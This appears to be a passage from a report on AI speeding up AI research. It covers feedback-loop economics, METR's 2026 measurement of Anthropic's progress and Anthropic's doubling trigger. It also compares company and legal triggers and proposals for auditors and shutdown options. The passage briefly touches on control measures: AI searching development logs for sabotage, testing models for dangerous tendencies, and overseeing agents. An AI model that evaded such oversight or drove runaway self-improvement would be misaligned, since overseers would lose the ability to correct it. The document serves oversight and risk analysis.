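Evolution also didn't select chimpanzees or early humans for engineering, so nothing rewarded small improvements in designing machines. AI companies, by contrast, train their models directly on programming and mathematics and test them constantly, so they should see weak versions of these abilities long before strong ones. That is a good reason to expect smoother progress in skills that companies can score. There is less reason to expect this for skills that are hard to score, such as choosing a research direction, which might improve mainly as a side effect of other training, much as engineering did in humans.

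A single case also can't show where a threshold lies. Fermi could extrapolate to the critical layer because he had many readings from the same pile. The human case is a single jump in a different kind of system, and we might not be here to discuss it if it hadn't happened. The factor of three or four in brain size doesn't transfer to AI either. By the figures Yudkowsky and Soares give, one of them an unofficial estimate, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. METR's time horizon stayed on roughly the same exponential curve throughout. Tripling a model's size evidently doesn't produce a sudden break every time. The human case is therefore better evidence that such thresholds can exist than that AI will probably meet one.

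Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that a system may work only once each of several abilities is good enough. This idea doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees. The abilities' success rates multiply, like those of the steps in a long task. Suppose a project needs four abilities, three of which work 95 percent of the time while the fourth, long-term memory, works 5 percent of the time. The project succeeds about 4 percent of the time. Raising memory to 95 percent lifts that to 81 percent, with no change in the other three. An AI system with one serious weakness could therefore improve a great deal soon after someone fixes it, and earlier tests of its overall performance would understate how close it was to that improvement.

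Their main conclusion is that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They write that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end" to this conclusion, which requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people.

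## AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI could speed up AI research, which would in turn produce better AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Economists now think it depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. The process can run away only if that factor exceeds one, as in a uranium chain reaction. Most recent estimates put the factor fairly close to one, some above and some below. In November 2026 METR reported that progress at one leading AI company had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

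### Around the loop

One turn of the AI research feedback loop has four steps:

1. A company's current AI model helps with research, for example by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results.
2. With this help, researchers find better algorithms sooner. A better algorithm lets a model reach the same level of ability with less computing power.
3. The company uses these algorithms to train a more capable model.
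4. The new model takes over more of the research, or does it better, and the next turn begins.

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that software improvements can make AI much more capable on the chips that already exist. This is its reply to sceptics, who often object that AI couldn't design and build better chips fast enough for an explosion. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the computing needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years. There is also a second feedback loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calculation because it is slower.

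Whether AI that speeds up AI research leads to explosive growth depends on how strong the feedback loop is. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without such growth, so the existence of a loop is little evidence by itself that it will happen.

### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if software improves at a rising percentage rate even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. They express the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Their basic condition is

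(effect of software on discovery) + (effect of AI ability on discovery) × (effect of software on AI ability) > 1

"Discovery" here means the amount of new improvement researchers find each month. The first term is the direct effect of past improvements, which can give researchers something to build on but can also use up the easy ideas. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this term is well below one. The product of the other two terms represents the AI research feedback loop. The total has to exceed one for the percentage growth rate to rise, because if software becomes twice as good, monthly improvement must more than double.

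These terms are hard to measure, so the economists rearrange the condition into three quantities whose product must exceed one:

- **The returns to research effort, r.** This is how many times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year.
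- **The effect of AI ability on research effort.** This is how much more research a company gets done when its models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. It is the hardest of the three to measure.
- **The effect of software on AI ability.** Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

With r at 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last. To keep up the pace, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling must double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from what engineers report about their productivity, that the actual figure has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At 9 percent, 4.5 points multiply research effort by only about 1.5. The product of the three quantities is about 0.6, so the loop doesn't yet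 sustain itself, though the researchers think the figure has been rising.

Even at a factor of 0.6, the loop multiplies the growth in human research effort, much as a shut-down reactor multiplies neutrons from an outside source. If that growth continues steadily and computing power stays fixed, software will eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help. A company's progress could therefore double in speed while its loop stayed below the threshold.

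The conclusion that the loop is below one is also fragile. If r were 1.9 instead of 1, each point would need to add only about 8 percent to research effort, so the estimated 9 percent would put the loop above one.

### What r implies about speed

The role of r is easiest to see if AI systems do all the research, research labour grows in proportion to software, and systems working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before (2^(1/1.2)). But the previous doubling has doubled the research labour, so the work takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

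The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years | no limit |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

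When r is above one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. This is the sum 1/(1 − k) again, with that fraction, 0.89 or 0.72, in place of k. When r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still improves a thousandfold in about 12 years.

Crossing the threshold makes little visible difference at first. Five doublings take 30 months at r = 1 and 24 months at r = 1.2, a gap that people watching noisy benchmark scores could easily miss.

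Duplicated work would slow progress further. Suppose doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by only 41 percent because many of them try the same ideas. For the same measured r of 1.2, each doubling then takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes almost nine years in total instead of 4.6.

### Estimates of r

The value of r depends on how the gains from more research compare with the growing difficulty of the problems. Some of the easiest gains in AI are already gone. For instance, a company can remove duplicated text from its training data only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r and adds a new one, based mainly on how quickly the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen.

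| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Eth and Davidson give another estimate, but only as a range from 1 to 4. Most of the central figures are above 1, but the ranges are too wide to support a firm conclusion. Findings from chess programs and image classifiers may also not apply well to research on large language models.

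Even for language models, researchers disagree about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from threefold to tenfold a year. If research inputs triple each year, threefold progress gives an r of 1, while tenfold progress gives about 2.1. All of this evidence comes from years when companies were also rapidly adding computing power. If some of the progress depended on that growth, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

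### When several companies share improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route. Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a recursive reproduction number that works like R in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after the whole development process, including safety checks, failed tests and waiting for human reviewers, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above one, a small extra improvement leads to a bigger one in the next generation of models. If R is below one, the effect of that improvement fades.

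In this model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing R, so the speed of progress alone doesn't establish whether the loop has passed the threshold. To find out, a company would have to measure how much the improvements in one generation of models contribute to the next.

R can exceed one for the industry even when it is below one at every company. For example, if there are two companies, an improvement at one might lead to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at its rival, which reads the first company's papers, hires its staff or uses its models. Each company alone would have an R of 0.7, and its gains would fade. Together they have an R of 1.1, because each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much improvement across both companies in the next round. This is the reverse of the measles problem, because each company looks safe when assessed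 separately even though the industry is not.

Burtsev also finds that a loop can rise above one and later fall back below it. As a research approach nears its limits, σ rises until it outweighs the gains from better AI. A new approach could then start another period of growth.

### The time each turn takes

A new AI model takes months to build and test, which limits how fast the loop can grow. In Burtsev's model, however much research a company does in parallel, an extra improvement can multiply by at most R per development cycle. With six-month cycles, the gain would take at least seven years to double if R is 1.05, but could double in ten months if R is 1.5. Delayed neutrons slowed the growth of the reaction in Fermi's pile in much the same way.

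The philosopher Toby Ord points out that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. In the table above, the eleventh doubling at r = 1.9 would take about a week, and later ones hours and then seconds. No company can train, test and deploy a large model in seconds, so growth must stop following the formula at some point, as world population did.

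Ord's point rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be dangerously fast. If each turn took three months and doubled software efficiency, efficiency would rise 16-fold in a year and about 4,000-fold in three. Some turns may also be much shorter than a full training run, because better tools for an existing model, or a cheaper way to run it, can help researchers within days.

### Doing more tasks and doing them efficiently

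The usual model, which uses a single number for r, assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Copies of a weak AI model have the same limitation.

Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

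If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that still need people limit how fast projects finish. Suppose humans have to do 10 percent of the work in every project after AI has finished the rest. Even if AI did its 90 percent instantly, projects would finish only ten times as fast. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, companies have to spread the same chips over more tasks, which adds no AI labour.

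Tadepalli gives each kind of progress its own version of r, and both must exceed one for an explosion to occur. The estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, an explosion occurred 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development.

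The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

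The capability estimate is less well supported than the simulations suggest. Tadepalli assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take humans longer, and that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs humans. But METR's repeated runs with GPT-5 showed that length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. If choosing a research direction is hard for AI for reasons unrelated to length, the human share of the work could stop shrinking while the horizon kept growing.

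### METR's measurements at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied the loop in which AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic during that period. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

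METR saw data on unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

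METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

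METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two. From all its evidence, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speedup as a trigger.

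The 95 percent interval understates how much the result depends on the method. With other reasonable choices, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this drop could mean that Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

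Part of the rise may also be a single jump. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's graph and found that it fits fairly well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A larger model could cause such a jump without any feedback loop, but the faster growth afterwards would still need an explanation.

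METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. With the lower estimate of 1.4, it would account for about 0.3 of the extra 0.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are among the redacted material, so outsiders have to take the 80 percent estimate largely on trust.

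METR's judgement is worth taking seriously because it saw far more than anyone else outside the company and was frank about the redactions. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. The result also went against some informed expectations. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

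METR reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. (Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.) The argument has three steps:

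1. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power. Computing power is not growing any faster, so software alone has to supply the whole acceleration. It would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, speeding up labour tenfold speeds up discovery only by the square root of ten, or about three. To make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast, labour therefore has to be 4 to 9 times as fast.
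3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, each improvement takes more work than it otherwise would have, so the current figure must be higher still. Cotra suggests about ten.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate some work and spend time coordinating. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to the one Cotra describes.

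The calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same method implies that software must improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and labour must be about three times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra accepts that a figure substantially above or below ten is plausible.

Other evidence on researchers' productivity doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the same figure to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. METR's surveys of technical workers found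 self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold gains from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

Cotra's argument also gives sceptics some support. If making researchers ten times as fast only doubles overall progress, something other than labour is already limiting research.

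### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

The most likely obstacle is computing power for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Most of the rest went to experiments and other models it didn't release. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, most of the ideas may have to wait to be tested.

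How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A better researcher might choose more promising experiments, test ideas on smaller models or spot a flaw before running anything. At one extreme, labour substitutes for computing power so well that the loop hardly slows. At the other, each idea needs a fixed amount of computing, so extra labour adds nothing once all the chips are in use. Cotra uses a square root, which assumes something in between.

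In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other in AI research, using differences in how leading companies responded to changes in the costs of both. Their two specifications gave opposite answers. In the simpler one, labour and computing power substitute for each other fairly easily. The other accounts for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, and there each is of little use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

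A better test would be for a company to randomly assign extra staff or AI labour to some teams and extra computing power to others, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Other obstacles might end an acceleration. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses its chips at 50 percent of their maximum speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows until AI learns to help with the remaining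 parts.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI learns most easily from tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of AI research, so the loop could run quickly while AI improved much more slowly at work with unclear goals. METR's measurement can't rule this out, because it covers well-specified tasks. Naam adds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations implied. A narrow acceleration would still matter if, for example, it produced systems that were very good at hacking, since computers can check much of that work too.

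None of these obstacles is certain to hold. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for any one of them is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's team at Anthropic found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the best-informed judgement available, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

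## A company rule that triggers when AI doubles the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a rule for the situation METR described. If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, the company should have stronger safeguards in place and let outsiders review its account of the risks. During 2026, progress came so close to this threshold that Anthropic and outside readers disagreed about whether it had been reached.

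### What sets the trigger off, and what follows

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways of meeting the trigger:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

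Doubling the rate of progress means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Suppose computing power and software efficiency each used to triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so at double the rate, one year has to bring the same 81-fold gain.

The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. In July Anthropic added that the trigger does not go off if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The company wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and the trend may continue if other factors keep cancelling out AI's help. It concedes that the start of such a runaway "has proven difficult to operationalize".

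Anthropic plans to have several safeguards ready by the time AI doubles the pace of progress. It wants to finish a set of ambitious security projects and test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. It plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for sabotage. It also wants its own testers to be better at getting around its models' safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. The security projects were under way by April, according to Anthropic (2026).

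The firmest requirement is outside review. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the trigger and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

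Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, and reaching the trigger is not one of them. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safety measures fall short of theirs. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

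The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The report needs both bodies' approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

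Anthropic's earlier promise was stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that until February 2026 the company promised to stop training any model that reached a certain level unless it could be sure the model would be safe. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the new policy, if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

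*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. This is a fair reading of the old policy. But a promise that lapses under competition protects least when companies are racing, which is also when the feedback loop is most likely to speed up.

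### From "very low" to "may imminently meet"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the argument for this conclusion. METR thought that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model gave little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the answer options were crude. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

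The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in mid-August and covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was also "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that scores on the company's clearest tests were already so high that they no longer registered improvements.

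Anthropic had a newer test for whether AI could replace its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as a set of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. A model has to find the cause of each problem. Claude Mythos Preview found 54.8 percent of the causes, and an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, found 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company planned to keep Model 2 for internal use and was not slowing development broadly.

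The private version of the August report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

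According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September. In the first week of November, the company filed the document US firms must publish before selling shares to the public. Cotra quotes Anthropic's warning there that it "may imminently meet" the trigger.

On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already met the trigger. The next day, Cotra wrote that, based on METR's findings and the policy's wording, the trigger seemed to have been met.

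### Had the trigger gone off?

METR's main estimate was 1.9, but other reasonable methods could have given anything from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is too wide to tell a speed-up of 1.8 from one of 2.2, so the August statement that the speed-up was below two and the November estimate of about two could describe the same rate of progress.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The policy requires the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, and METR's baseline may not be that pace. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. If the company's fastest three generations improved 15 percent faster than METR's baseline, a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.65. Someone could probably find a defensible baseline to argue either that the trigger had gone off or that it hadn't.

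For the trigger to go off, it only has to be plausible that AI contributed substantially to the doubling. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which easily meets that test. If AI had to double the pace by itself, the trigger would not have gone off, because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's guess that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

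Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, particularly since the policy counts a doubling even if Anthropic only expects it. But her reading assumes that METR's baseline is close to the policy's. For the July models, the published evidence supports "plausible" but not much more.

The people who have to settle such questions have a stake in the answer. Declaring the trigger met would bring outside review and unwelcome attention while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But they also have reasons to disclose faster progress. Investors may like to hear about it, and a company that leaves a known risk out of a share-offering document can be sued. That liability may be one reason the November warning was blunter than the August report, although the evidence had also grown by then.

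Most of that evidence is secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up. This is a serious argument, since faster rivals could strengthen the feedback loop across the industry. METR reported the reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

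Anthropic nonetheless let METR see much more than it had to. METR called the access "unprecedented" and, according to Brinsa, kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Only weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had been written under tighter terms. It drew on the company's report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it cut nothing. For the November work, Anthropic could only redact, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Without this arrangement, the public would not know that "not yet by a factor of 2" referred to a private estimate just below two.

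### How early the warning comes

Anthropic called the trigger a "potential early warning" in its August report. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic most fears a thousandfold to ten-billionfold gain in one year, compared with an 81-fold gain in the policy's example of doubled progress.

This view has some support, because progress can double while the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself. In that case, a trigger set at a doubling leaves some margin before the loop becomes self-sustaining. But progress also doubles when the loop is already self-sustaining, so the trigger could go off in either case.

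Measuring a rate also takes time. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the recent pace, and its judgement on the models of 15 July appeared 113 days later. In that time, a company working at twice the old pace makes progress that would previously have taken seven and a half months. Anthropic's schedule could produce a similar delay, since its reports may be six months apart and describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. It also promises a separate analysis if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30-day deadline for that analysis runs only from the decision.

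Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured triggers with milder consequences may make sense. The replacement test would not give an earlier warning, because a model that could do the work of every researcher could already run most of the loop by itself.

### Triggers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI that improves itself. A model is rated "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Such a model must have stronger security. A model is rated "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, AI makes generational improvements possible in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. OpenAI has committed to halting development at that point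 until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's "Critical" level therefore has heavier consequences than Anthropic's trigger but takes effect later. If the pace of progress doubled every year, going from twice the old pace to five times would take about 16 months, and the fivefold pace would then have to last several months. OpenAI describes its speed criterion as a lagging indicator and uses the arrival of a superhuman researcher as the leading one.

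The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has both kinds of trigger. One applies when AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and the other when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Substantially" leaves more room for judgement than "double", which avoids disputes over near misses such as 1.97 but gives outsiders less to check. DeepMind uses early-warning tests with alert levels below the triggers. These are meant to give it time to study a model more closely before the model reaches a trigger.

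### Triggers in law

Lawmakers have mostly based their rules on the computing power used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

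| Trigger | Measures | When it would go off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, doubled progress | Rate | After months of faster progress, possibly before the loop sustains itself |
| Anthropic, replacement of researchers | Ability | Late, when AI could run most of the loop |
| OpenAI, "High" | Ability, judged by help to researchers | Early, while people still lead the research |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Ability or a fivefold rate | Late |
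| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate | Depends on what counts as substantial |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability | Late, though alerts should come before it |
| EU AI Act | Input | Before training ends |
| California's SB 53 | Input, plus revenue for the heaviest duties | Before training ends |

A compute level has a big advantage over the other triggers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. This leaves little room to argue about baselines.

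The weakness of a compute threshold is that computing power is only loosely related to danger. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so the European threshold can't separate today's most advanced models from much weaker ones. Better software also makes it easier to stay under the threshold. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling as fast as it did for GPT-2, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ two years later. A compute threshold works reasonably well for deciding which companies to watch, but not for detecting whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

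SB 53 partly fills this gap by making large developers publish their own safety frameworks, including the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow these frameworks, and they must justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size. It is unclear how far the law covers Anthropic's doubling trigger, because the company uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its voluntary policy.

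### Proposals for stronger oversight

In September 2026, Chan and others proposed four measures for governments and companies facing an accelerating loop: auditors embedded in AI companies, indicators that companies must report, a limit on how fast AI capabilities can grow, and options for a shutdown. Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how well each might work.

Embedded auditors are the closest to existing practice. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a trial of the idea. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. But as long as this is voluntary, each company can choose whom it admits and end the arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. A legal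 requirement would remove that choice and also cover companies that have never invited auditors.

Anthropic has also proposed three indicators other than the pace of progress: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. The first should start to rise before progress speeds up, so it could give an earlier warning than the doubling trigger. Requiring reports from every large developer would also help with the baseline problem, because METR's estimate fell considerably when it included other companies' models.

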